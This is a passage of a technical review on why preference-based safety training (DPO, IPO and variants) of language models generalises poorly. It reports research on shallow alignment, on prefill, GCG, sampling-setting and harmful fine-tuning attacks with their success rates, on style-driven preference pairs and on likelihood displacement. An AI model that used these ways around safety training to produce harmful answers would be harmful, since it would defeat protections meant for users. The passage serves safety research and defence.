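The DPO loss compares two finished responses from the training data. In use, a model has to write its own response one token at a time, often to a prompt unlike any in that data, so it can learn to rank safe responses higher and still write harmful ones. For example, the models that Kumar and colleagues trained on their cleaned pairs usually assigned higher probability to the safe response in held-out pairs, but still answered many harmful benchmark requests.

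Researchers have found several reasons why a model that fits its preference data may still answer harmful requests. Training may change little beyond the opening of a response. The model may learn the style of the preferred responses instead of their safety. Training may also make both the safe and the unsafe response less likely, which makes other, worse responses more likely.

### Training that mostly changes the opening

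The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and on the tokens before it. For a harmful response $h$ with first token $h_1$,

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\cdot\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can push this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The model then almost never begins the harmful response, but it will finish it if given the beginning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) calls this shallow safety alignment. The log-ratios in the DPO loss are sums over tokens, so a large change in the probabilities of the first few tokens can be enough to make that loss small too.

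To measure the depth of safety training, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They gave a base model and its safety-trained version the same request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and compared the two models' predictions for token $k$:

$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big]$$

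For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, this divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model predicted much the same continuation as the base model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the first token to about 0.5 by the twentieth.

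In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, on the HEx-PHI requests. It answered 68.6% of them harmfully. When they forced its answers to begin with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1%. Refusals in ordinary text rarely lead into the refused instructions, so the base model tends to keep refusing once its answer starts that way. To make a model look safe, training therefore only has to make a few opening phrases more likely, and the chat version of Llama-2-7B did open 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

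Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why gradient descent tends to find this solution. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, a small change in its parameters hardly alters that token's probability, so the token contributes little to the gradient. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable even for a base model, so the updates concentrate on the first few words. They prove this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, assuming that every token beyond some position is almost certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5. The theorem therefore describes a tendency, and real training can change later tokens more than it would in the idealised case.

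Training data may also contribute. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write examples in which an answer begins with bomb-making instructions and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always begins with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in what to do after one.

These measurements come from chat models trained with mixtures of methods, so they don't isolate the effect of DPO. Kumar and colleagues found that plain DPO did lower the log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, by an average of 3.3, which corresponds to a token becoming roughly 27 times less likely. So DPO can affect a response well beyond its opening, though in their experiments this was not enough to stop prefill attacks.

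Shallow training limits transfer because the protection depends on how the answer starts. The model can use the same opening refusal for many topics, but a disguise that leads it to start its answer differently can remove the protection on all of them. This fits the Egida results, where attack success varied far more by attack style than by topic, although Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not measure changes token by token. Sampling settings can matter too. Qi and colleagues varied them, without rewording any request, and obtained harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests.

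Later training can undo shallow protection just as easily. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 100 harmful examples, and six gradient steps raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning again changed the first few tokens most. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, the rate after the full attack was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

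Their main remedy is to train the model to recover from a bad start. They built 256 examples from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came straight after the request, and in the other half it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to preserve its usefulness. The attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

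| Test | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens at the start | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens at the start | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG attack, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The gains against GCG and changed sampling settings are more interesting because the recovery examples were not modeled on either.

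However, learning to recover from harmful text at one position carries over only partly to other positions. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in a similar way and then inserted 25 tokens of harmful text into its responses. The model answered harmfully 3.8% of the time when the text came at the start of an answer and 18.4% of the time when it came partway through a refusal. Training on harmful text at varying positions reduced the latter rate to 2.7%. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, so how much DPO would gain from the same examples is an open question.

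Bach and colleagues instead penalised the tokens that a base model favours more than its safety-trained version does. Prefill attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat then succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 23.0%. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful words. This suggests that safety training changes a model's general writing style as well as how likely it is to help with harmful requests.

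The main problem may be that models detect harm but don't turn that information into a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of responses. The model's internal state at those tokens separated harmful from harmless responses more and more clearly as the response went on, while its state at ordinary text tokens separated them much less clearly.

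*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow alignment as the normal condition of current language models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that safety training through step-by-step reasoning keeps the divergence high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. But as Qi and colleagues note, divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, not whether it moved in a safer direction, so attacks are still needed to test the result.

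### Pairs that a model can tell apart by style

Developers often take the preferred response in a pair from a stronger model, assuming that better examples teach better behaviour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*More is Less*, 2025) tested this assumption on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, then ran DPO. Every DPO run used the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and they changed only the responses in each pair and how they chose the preferred one.

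In one version of the preference data, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. In another, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. In a third, the researchers applied the same reward model to a pool of answers from 11 models, including GPT-4o and four larger open models. They also trained on the dataset's original human-labelled pairs.

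For the evaluation, GPT-4o scored answers to the first 100 requests in AdvBench from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Wang and colleagues call the result an attack success rate, but the requests are plainly worded, so it is a harmful response rate in the usual sense:

| Model | GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | Original human-labelled pairs | Best and worst from 11 models | Best and worst of the model's own |
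|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 22% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 27% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66% | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 41% | 39% | 29% |

Training on each model's own answers gave the lowest rate on all six models, and training on the GPT-4o pairs gave a much higher one. Rates were similarly high, between 33% and 69%, when the chosen answers came from a larger open model instead of GPT-4o. The pattern was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with 10,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF.

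The training loss suggested the opposite. With the GPT-4o pairs, it fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With $\beta = 0.1$, a loss that low means the log-ratio gap had grown to about 50 or more. When the pairs used the model's own answers, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to superficial differences between responses from the two sources. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly every chosen response close to 1 and nearly every rejected response close to 0. On the self-generated pairs, the scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped. If GPT-4o has a recognisable style, DPO can lower the loss by making that style more likely, regardless of the response's content. The model may then imitate GPT-4o's style while giving instructions that GPT-4o would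 have withheld.

Across all the models and datasets, the safest results came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. When the classifier could hardly tell the responses apart, the pairs probably differed too little in safety or had contradictory labels. The datasets also differed in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that separability caused the difference in safety.

The researchers could not identify the superficial feature the model exploited. They started with a dataset that set PKU-SafeRLHF's preferred answers against the model's own. Training on it had given a harmful response rate of 51%. Matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses brought the rate to 49%, removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses left it at 53%. "Style" is therefore still a reasonable guess, but these results rule out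 some of the obvious candidates.

Part of the result may have another explanation. For the direct pairings, Wang and colleagues treated one source's responses as chosen and the other's as rejected, without checking which response was safer. This can put the less safe response in the chosen position when the chosen responses come from PKU-SafeRLHF, since Kumar and colleagues found in their audit that most of its preferred responses were unsafe. A model with some safety training might well have refused the same prompt, and the pair would then teach it to prefer the harmful answer. Consistent with this, replacing only the rejected responses in the original pairs with the model's own raised the harmful response rate by 27 to 37 points on every model. This explanation applies less to the GPT-4o pairs, since GPT-4o presumably refused most of the harmful prompts.

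The two versions that used a reward model give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in who wrote the answers. In this comparison, self-generated data did better by 10 to 15 points on three models but by only 2 or 3 points on the others. With 100 test prompts, a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, although self-generated data did better on every model.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a cruder measure that counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a standard refusal phrase. By this measure, the 11-model pool was best or tied for best on all six models. GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide, because an answer can avoid harm without saying "I cannot". The two measures sometimes differ widely, as with Mistral-7B-v0.1 trained on the original pairs, which scored 90% on the phrase count and 4% with GPT-4o as the judge.

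Garcia-Gasulla et al. and Brito et al. both made their models safer using chosen responses from a stronger or different model. In both cases, the rejected response was the trained model's own harmful answer, so the two responses in every pair differed in safety. This difference may matter more than whether both responses came from the same model.

Ordinary capability tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. When Wang and colleagues used the same methods to build preference pairs for general prompts, each model's average scores on five standard benchmarks differed by no more than about two points between methods. A team that chose its data-generation method by such scores would have had no reason to avoid the pairings that did worst on safety.

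Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, also found that a larger margin between chosen and rejected responses can accompany worse safety. They estimated how much a prompt reduces a model's uncertainty about each response, a quantity they call mutual information:

$$I(x,y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, and $H(y\mid x)$ is the same average with the prompt. The researchers split 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs into a balanced half, where the two responses had similar values, and an unbalanced half, where the values were far apart. Two models reached larger reward margins but were less safe when trained on the unbalanced half. For Mistral-7B, the difference was only 1.28 points on StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, and 4 points on XSTest.

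Zhao and colleagues' remedy, B-DPO, weights each log-ratio in the loss, giving the smaller weight to the response with the higher mutual information. This keeps the model from fitting one response in a pair much faster than the other. They report a safety improvement of 8.01% over baseline methods for Qwen2-7B on StrongREJECT. A developer can apply the method to an existing dataset, which takes fewer resources than generating new pairs for every model.

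### When the safe response becomes less likely too

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the safe and harmful responses. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 therefore give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though a log-ratio of −5 means the safe response is about 150 times less likely than before training. Other responses gain the probability it loses, and the preference pair contains no information about whether they are safe.

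*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training while the loss also falls. Displacement can be harmless, for instance when probability moves from one refusal to a similar one. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic when probability moves to responses much worse than the chosen one.

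In the first experiments, training a model to prefer one answer over another made the preferred answer less likely. Each experiment used one-word answers and a single prompt, taken from a set of statements that a model has to agree or disagree with. Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". These figures are averages over ten runs, taken at the point in training where the drop was largest.

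The cause lies in how a model represents words. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and the model scores the token by multiplying this vector with its current internal state. Razin and colleagues show that, for a single pair of one-token answers, any other token gains probability in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

apart from a term that is the same for all of those tokens. What counts is therefore the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors, and two similar answers have most of their meaning in common, which cancels out.

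As a simplified example, suppose that each word has a position on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the difference between them, −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. Each word's score changes by its position times 0.5, so "No" changes by −0.5, "Never" by −0.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" is the only word whose score rises.

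Refusals can behave in the same way. Razin and colleagues took two models that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the researchers always ranked a refusal above a non-refusal. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO solely to make it refuse.

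It instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Both models complied with some requests for which they had originally written two refusals.

More than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal over another. Training only on those pairs lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full set, and so did training only on pairs with two non-refusals. This helps explain why Xu and colleagues got a safer model when they removed pairs whose responses were both unsafe or both safe.

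To find the troublesome pairs before training, Razin and colleagues developed the centered hidden embedding similarity score, or CHES. A hidden embedding is the vector that represents the text so far inside the model. If $S_w$ is the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and $S_l$ the sum over the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

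A high CHES score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each hidden embedding directly, so the researchers tested the score experimentally. They ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by CHES, took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

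For the safety data, Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score, since long rejected responses otherwise tend to score high. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rates of both models. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates began to drop. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the decline, though it raised refusal rates less than the filter did. They observed displacement under IPO as well, so changing the loss doesn't necessarily remove it.

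Training on pairs of a model's own answers made models much less safe in Razin and colleagues' experiments, whereas in *More is Less* such pairs worked best. Razin and colleagues' human-labelled pairs from a varied set of models caused no displacement. Self-generated pairs probably work when one response is clearly safer than the other, and fail when the two are very similar. For *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues sampled several answers from models that still gave many harmful ones, and kept the best and the worst. Razin and colleagues sampled only two, from models that usually refused.

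If a recipe generates its preference pairs from the model being trained, applying it to a new model will produce different data, even with the same prompts and code. An unsafe model will supply many pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, while a safer model will supply mostly pairs of refusals. A method that worked well on the unsafe model could therefore damage the safer one. The same thing can happen within one project when a team keeps sampling new pairs from a model as it becomes safer.

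### A near-perfect training score with no change in behaviour

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports an especially wide gap between training scores and behaviour. One of its three failed attempts at DPO trained the first generation of this 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model on pairs the model had generated itself, each containing a good refusal and a harmful answer. A first round of 24 steps had no effect. After a second round of 153 steps, the model favoured the refusal in almost 100% of the training pairs, but it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its answers to four prompts from the training set had not changed.

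Displacement can't explain why the model still didn't produce the refusals, because training made them about 5,000 times more likely. Their average implicit reward rose by 0.85, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a log-ratio of 8.5.

The project's explanation is that the training score and free generation depend on different things. During training, the model receives the whole refusal, and its score can improve by raising the probability of tokens anywhere in that text. When it writes freely, the first token largely decides whether the answer will be a refusal, and a model with a strong tendency to comply may still begin with a helpful phrase. This is almost the reverse of shallow alignment, because here the opening did not change enough.

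*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes a more general form of the problem. DPO gives every token in a response equal weight, although the early tokens are the most uncertain and influence everything after them. In a long response, the many later tokens can outweigh the few early ones. The paper proposes cutting both responses in a pair to the length of the shorter one, so that the opening makes up a larger share of the text. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, this raised the win rate of a Llama-3 8B model trained with DPO from 16.9% to 28.4%, after correction for answer length.

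The Manacá result is weak evidence about how often such failures happen, because it comes from one small model, and zero refusals in 16 attempts are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 20%. However, the model's size alone doesn't explain the failure. The team later fine-tuned the second-generation model, which has the same architecture, directly on 1,539 examples of refusals mixed with helpful and general answers. Its refusal rate on 218 held-out harmful requests rose from about 1–3% to 97.2%.

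## Replacing the DPO loss with IPO or another objective

Some of the failures above follow from the form of the DPO loss, which depends only on the log-ratio gap and always rewards a wider one. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead sets a target for the gap. Models trained on the same safety pairs with either loss were about equally safe. Some other losses did much better than DPO and some did worse, but the experiments rarely controlled for how strongly each loss trained the model.

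### How IPO sets a target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that DPO belongs to a larger family of objectives. Each of them rewards the policy when annotators would prefer its responses to those of a fixed comparison policy $\mu$, and penalises it for moving away from the reference model:

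$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Here $p(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\Psi$ maps that probability to a reward, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO corresponds to the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.

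Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 91% increases the reward by about 2.3, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. At 100% the reward is infinite and outweighs any penalty, so the best policy never produces the losing response, whatever the value of $\tau$.

Preference data contain many such certainties, some of them accidental. If 80% of annotators would prefer one response and three annotators label the pair, all three will choose that response about half the time. With only one label per pair, every preference looks certain. The older procedure with a separate reward model suffers less from this, because the reward model usually fits the data imperfectly and gives finite rewards. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection.

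IPO uses the probability itself as the reward, $\Psi(q)=q$. The reward then lies between 0 and 1, and the penalty always matters. For any two responses, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}=\frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}$$

where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. The left-hand side is the log-ratio gap. The data contain only wins and losses, so IPO fits the gap $h$ to those, using each pair in both orders. In one order the chosen response won, and the target is $1/\tau$. In the other the rejected response lost, and the target is 0. Reversing the order only changes the sign of $h$, so the two squared errors are $(h-1/\tau)^2$ and $h^2$. Their average is smallest halfway between the two targets, and up to a constant it equals

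$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The target is 5 when $\tau=0.1$. The table compares this loss with DPO at $\beta=0.1$. The "push" is the weight each loss gives to widening or narrowing the gap. The two losses use different units, so only the direction and the change down each column are comparable.

| Log-ratio gap | DPO loss | DPO push | IPO loss | IPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
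| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50, wider | 25 | 10, wider |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.38, wider | 0 | none |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12, wider | 225 | 30, narrower |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007, wider | 2,025 | 90, narrower |

At a gap of 50, DPO still widens the gap slightly, while IPO strongly narrows it. In *More is Less*, training on pairs with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses produced gaps of that size within the first few steps.

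Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the idea on toy problems. In the simplest there are two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and annotators always prefer the same one. DPO moves towards producing that response 100% of the time for any $\tau$. IPO settles at 99.3% when $\tau=0.1$ and at 62% when $\tau=1$, so the penalty works as intended. Simulations with three responses gave the same contrast. None of these tests involved a language model. (*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) later developed an online version of IPO, which trains on responses that the policy writes itself.)

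### Whether safety data need a target

Safety pairs are often one-sided by design. Almost anyone would prefer a refusal to instructions for a burglary, and a team that keeps only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, as Kumar and colleagues did, removes most of the pairs people might disagree about. DPO's penalty has the least effect when preferences are this one-sided. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which includes an IPO version of its training method, similarly argues that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the penalty.

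But in a pair like the burglary example, the developer may want certainty. The instructions should have a probability close to zero, and it isn't obviously harmful for a loss to keep lowering it. Continuing to widen the gap becomes harmful when the label is wrong, or when the model can do so by changing something other than safety, such as its style. Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is less harmful, as they did for BeaverTails, so some labels may well be wrong or arbitrary. IPO also treats each label as certain, but it limits how far any one pair should move the model.

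A fixed target can also stop training too early, because it is set relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-probability, a policy with an IPO loss of zero still favours it. Suppose an unsafe model gives the burglary instructions a log-probability 12 higher than the refusal. With $\tau=0.1$, IPO reduces the difference to 7 and stops, whereas DPO would continue to reduce it. At a difference of 7, the instructions are still about 1,100 times as likely as the refusal.

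The target is therefore most likely to be too low for models that strongly tend to comply, the ones that most need safety training. In the failed Manacá experiment, raising the refusals' log-ratio by 8.5 didn't change what the model wrote, and an IPO target of 5 would have required less than that.

### Displacement under IPO

Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses become less likely while the loss falls, can occur under both IPO and DPO because both losses depend only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios to the reference model. With $\tau=0.1$, the IPO loss is zero when these log-ratios are +2 and −3, and also when they are −5 and −10. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to its value under the reference model,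 but doesn't keep either probability close to its own reference value.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where the data compare only two. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, no matter how much probability it gives the third. Their proof that IPO has a single best policy assumes that the data can include every response the policy might generate, and no preference dataset comes close to that.

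Razin and colleagues analysed displacement for any loss that is a convex function of the difference between the two log-probabilities, including IPO. They also repeated their one-word experiments with IPO instead of DPO and reported similar findings.

The similarity is unsurprising when there is only one training pair, because the gradient of either loss is then a number multiplied by the gradient of the gap. As long as the gap is below IPO's target, both losses move the parameters in the same direction and differ only in step size. With small steps of plain gradient descent, IPO follows the same path as DPO and stops at the target, so it can limit how far displacement goes but can't avoid it. With many pairs, the paths can diverge because the two losses weight the pairs differently.

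### Why equal settings do not mean equal training

Comparisons of DPO and IPO often use the same value for $\beta$ and $\tau$. Both numbers control the strength of the penalty, but they set it against rewards on different scales. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the chosen response in a pair, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the IPO loss at a gap of $\frac{2p-1}{2\tau}$. With both settings at 0.1, the best gaps are:

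| Annotators who prefer the chosen response | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

At the same setting, IPO keeps the policy much closer to the reference model than DPO does. Matching DPO would require lowering $\tau$ to about 0.022 for pairs with 80% agreement and to about 0.011 for pairs with 99% agreement. No single value makes the two losses equivalent, so a fair comparison requires tuning each separately.

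Papers also scale the IPO loss differently. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiply the squared error by $\tau$ in their published version. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives $(\tau h-\tfrac12)^2$, which is the squared error multiplied by $\tau^2$. The target is the same, but at $\tau=0.1$ the gradients are 10 or 100 times smaller than without the multiplier. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels this constant factor, but it still matters if a team limits the size of the gradients or adds another term to the loss.

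The difference is bigger if an implementation averages log-probabilities over tokens. The derivation sums them because it compares whole responses. For two 100-token responses, a summed gap of 5 requires an average shift of only 0.05 per token, while an averaged gap of 5 equals a summed gap of 500. With averaging and $\tau=0.1$, training would probably never reach the target, so IPO would keep widening the gap much as DPO does. The team would need to set $\tau$ to 10 to restore the original target.

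Averaging also changes how much each token counts. If a refusal has 20 tokens and the harmful instructions have 300, summing gives every token the same weight, while averaging gives each token of the refusal 15 times the weight of each token of the instructions. This might help a model learn to begin with a refusal, but the loss is no longer the one in the derivation. A paper that reports only "IPO with $\tau=0.1$" therefore leaves out an important detail, which is whether the loss sums or averages over tokens.

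### Five losses on the same safety pairs

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained four base models with DPO, IPO and three other variants as baselines for their own method, ShaPO. Every run used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a smaller release of the PKU-SafeRLHF data, with the same learning rate and $\beta=0.1$.

All three of the other variants address unreliable labels. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong and scores each pair partly as if its label were reversed:

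$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the reversed term and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, this loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on the correct labels. Dr.DPO (distributionally robustified DPO) keeps the DPO loss for each pair but changes how it combines the losses across pairs. It gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, since a pair that the model keeps ranking against its label may be mislabeled.

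The researchers tested the models on four outside sets of harmful prompts: Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, SaladBench and the safety part of HH-RLHF. Two safety judges labelled the answers. The average shares of harmful answers were:

| Training | Pythia-2.8B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.30% | 46.46% | 46.27% | 23.02% |
| DPO | 41.21% | 8.58% | 22.85% | 14.39% |
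| IPO | 42.58% | 8.45% | 20.42% | 14.00% |
| cDPO | 41.90% | 19.12% | 30.7% | 21.26% |
| rDPO | 39.67% | 3.27% | 3.97% | 3.18% |
| Dr.DPO | 23.90% | 1.20% | 2.09% | 1.05% |

Replacing DPO with IPO made little difference. On average, IPO was 2.4 points better on LLaMA-3-8B, slightly worse on Pythia-2.8B, and within half a point on the other two models. These averages appear to give more weight to the larger test sets. With a simple mean of the eight scores, IPO's lead on LLaMA-3-8B is 3.5 points.

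IPO and DPO differed most on HarmBench. IPO's rate was 7.5 or 11 points lower than DPO's on LLaMA-3-8B, depending on the judge, but 1.5 to 8 points higher on the two smallest models. Yang and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated runs, and Kumar and colleagues found that plain DPO runs on the same data can differ by several points. These results suggest that IPO preserved DPO's safety gain on unfamiliar prompts without clearly improving on it.

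One possible reason is that few pairs got far past IPO's target. Both losses push in the same direction up to a gap of 5, so a short training run may end before they start to push in different directions. Testing this would require the final gaps under each loss, or runs with several values of $\tau$.

### What else could explain the large differences

The differences between DPO and the variants designed for unreliable labels are much bigger. On LLaMA-3-8B, training with rDPO led to about a sixth as many harmful answers as training with DPO, and Dr.DPO led to fewer than a tenth as many. These differences are too large to dismiss as chance, but they may not come from better handling of wrong labels.

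The losses differ in how strongly they widen or narrow the gap at the same settings. Yang and colleagues don't report their value of $\varepsilon$, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.1. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap.

| Log-ratio gap | cDPO push | DPO push | rDPO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 50 | −0.09 | 0.007 | 0.13 |

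With these settings, cDPO has a target of about 22, so it resembles IPO with a higher target. By contrast, rDPO's push stays above 0.12 however large the gap becomes. The three losses rank in the same order by strength as by safety on all four models. An adaptive optimiser would cancel a constant difference in strength, but not the difference in how quickly the push fades.

rDPO may have done better mainly because it trained the models harder. DPO with a higher learning rate, a lower $\beta$ or more passes through the data might have narrowed the gap. Each baseline run on LLaMA-3-8B took 46 minutes on two GPUs, so a search over these settings would have been practical.

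Kumar and colleagues audited PKU-SafeRLHF and found very few inverted pairs, which is another reason to doubt the label-noise explanation. If the smaller release is similar, a method that corrects reversed labels had few clear reversals to correct, although there may be more among pairs with two unsafe responses.

Training strength explains Dr.DPO's results less well. Dr.DPO's gradient is identical to DPO's when every pair in a batch has the same gap, so its advantage should come from how it reweights the pairs. It may also have a real advantage when labels are wrong. When Yang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the training labels, DPO deteriorated sharply, while the variants designed for noise deteriorated somewhat less.

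The study didn't test harmless requests, so over-refusal could also account for part of the difference. Its other measure, a win rate judged by GPT-4.1-mini, can't rule this out, because a refusal would easily beat an unsafe reference answer in a comparison about safety. On prompts from the training distribution, Dr.DPO's answers beat the dataset's own chosen responses 82.5% of the time, compared with 69.2% for DPO.

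There is some evidence that harder training increases false refusals. Janiak and colleagues tuned the penalty in their reinforcement learning runs to keep the KL divergence from the reference model below 6, because false refusals rose steeply beyond that point. A 2% harmful response rate would be more impressive if the model still answered safe questions like those in XSTest.

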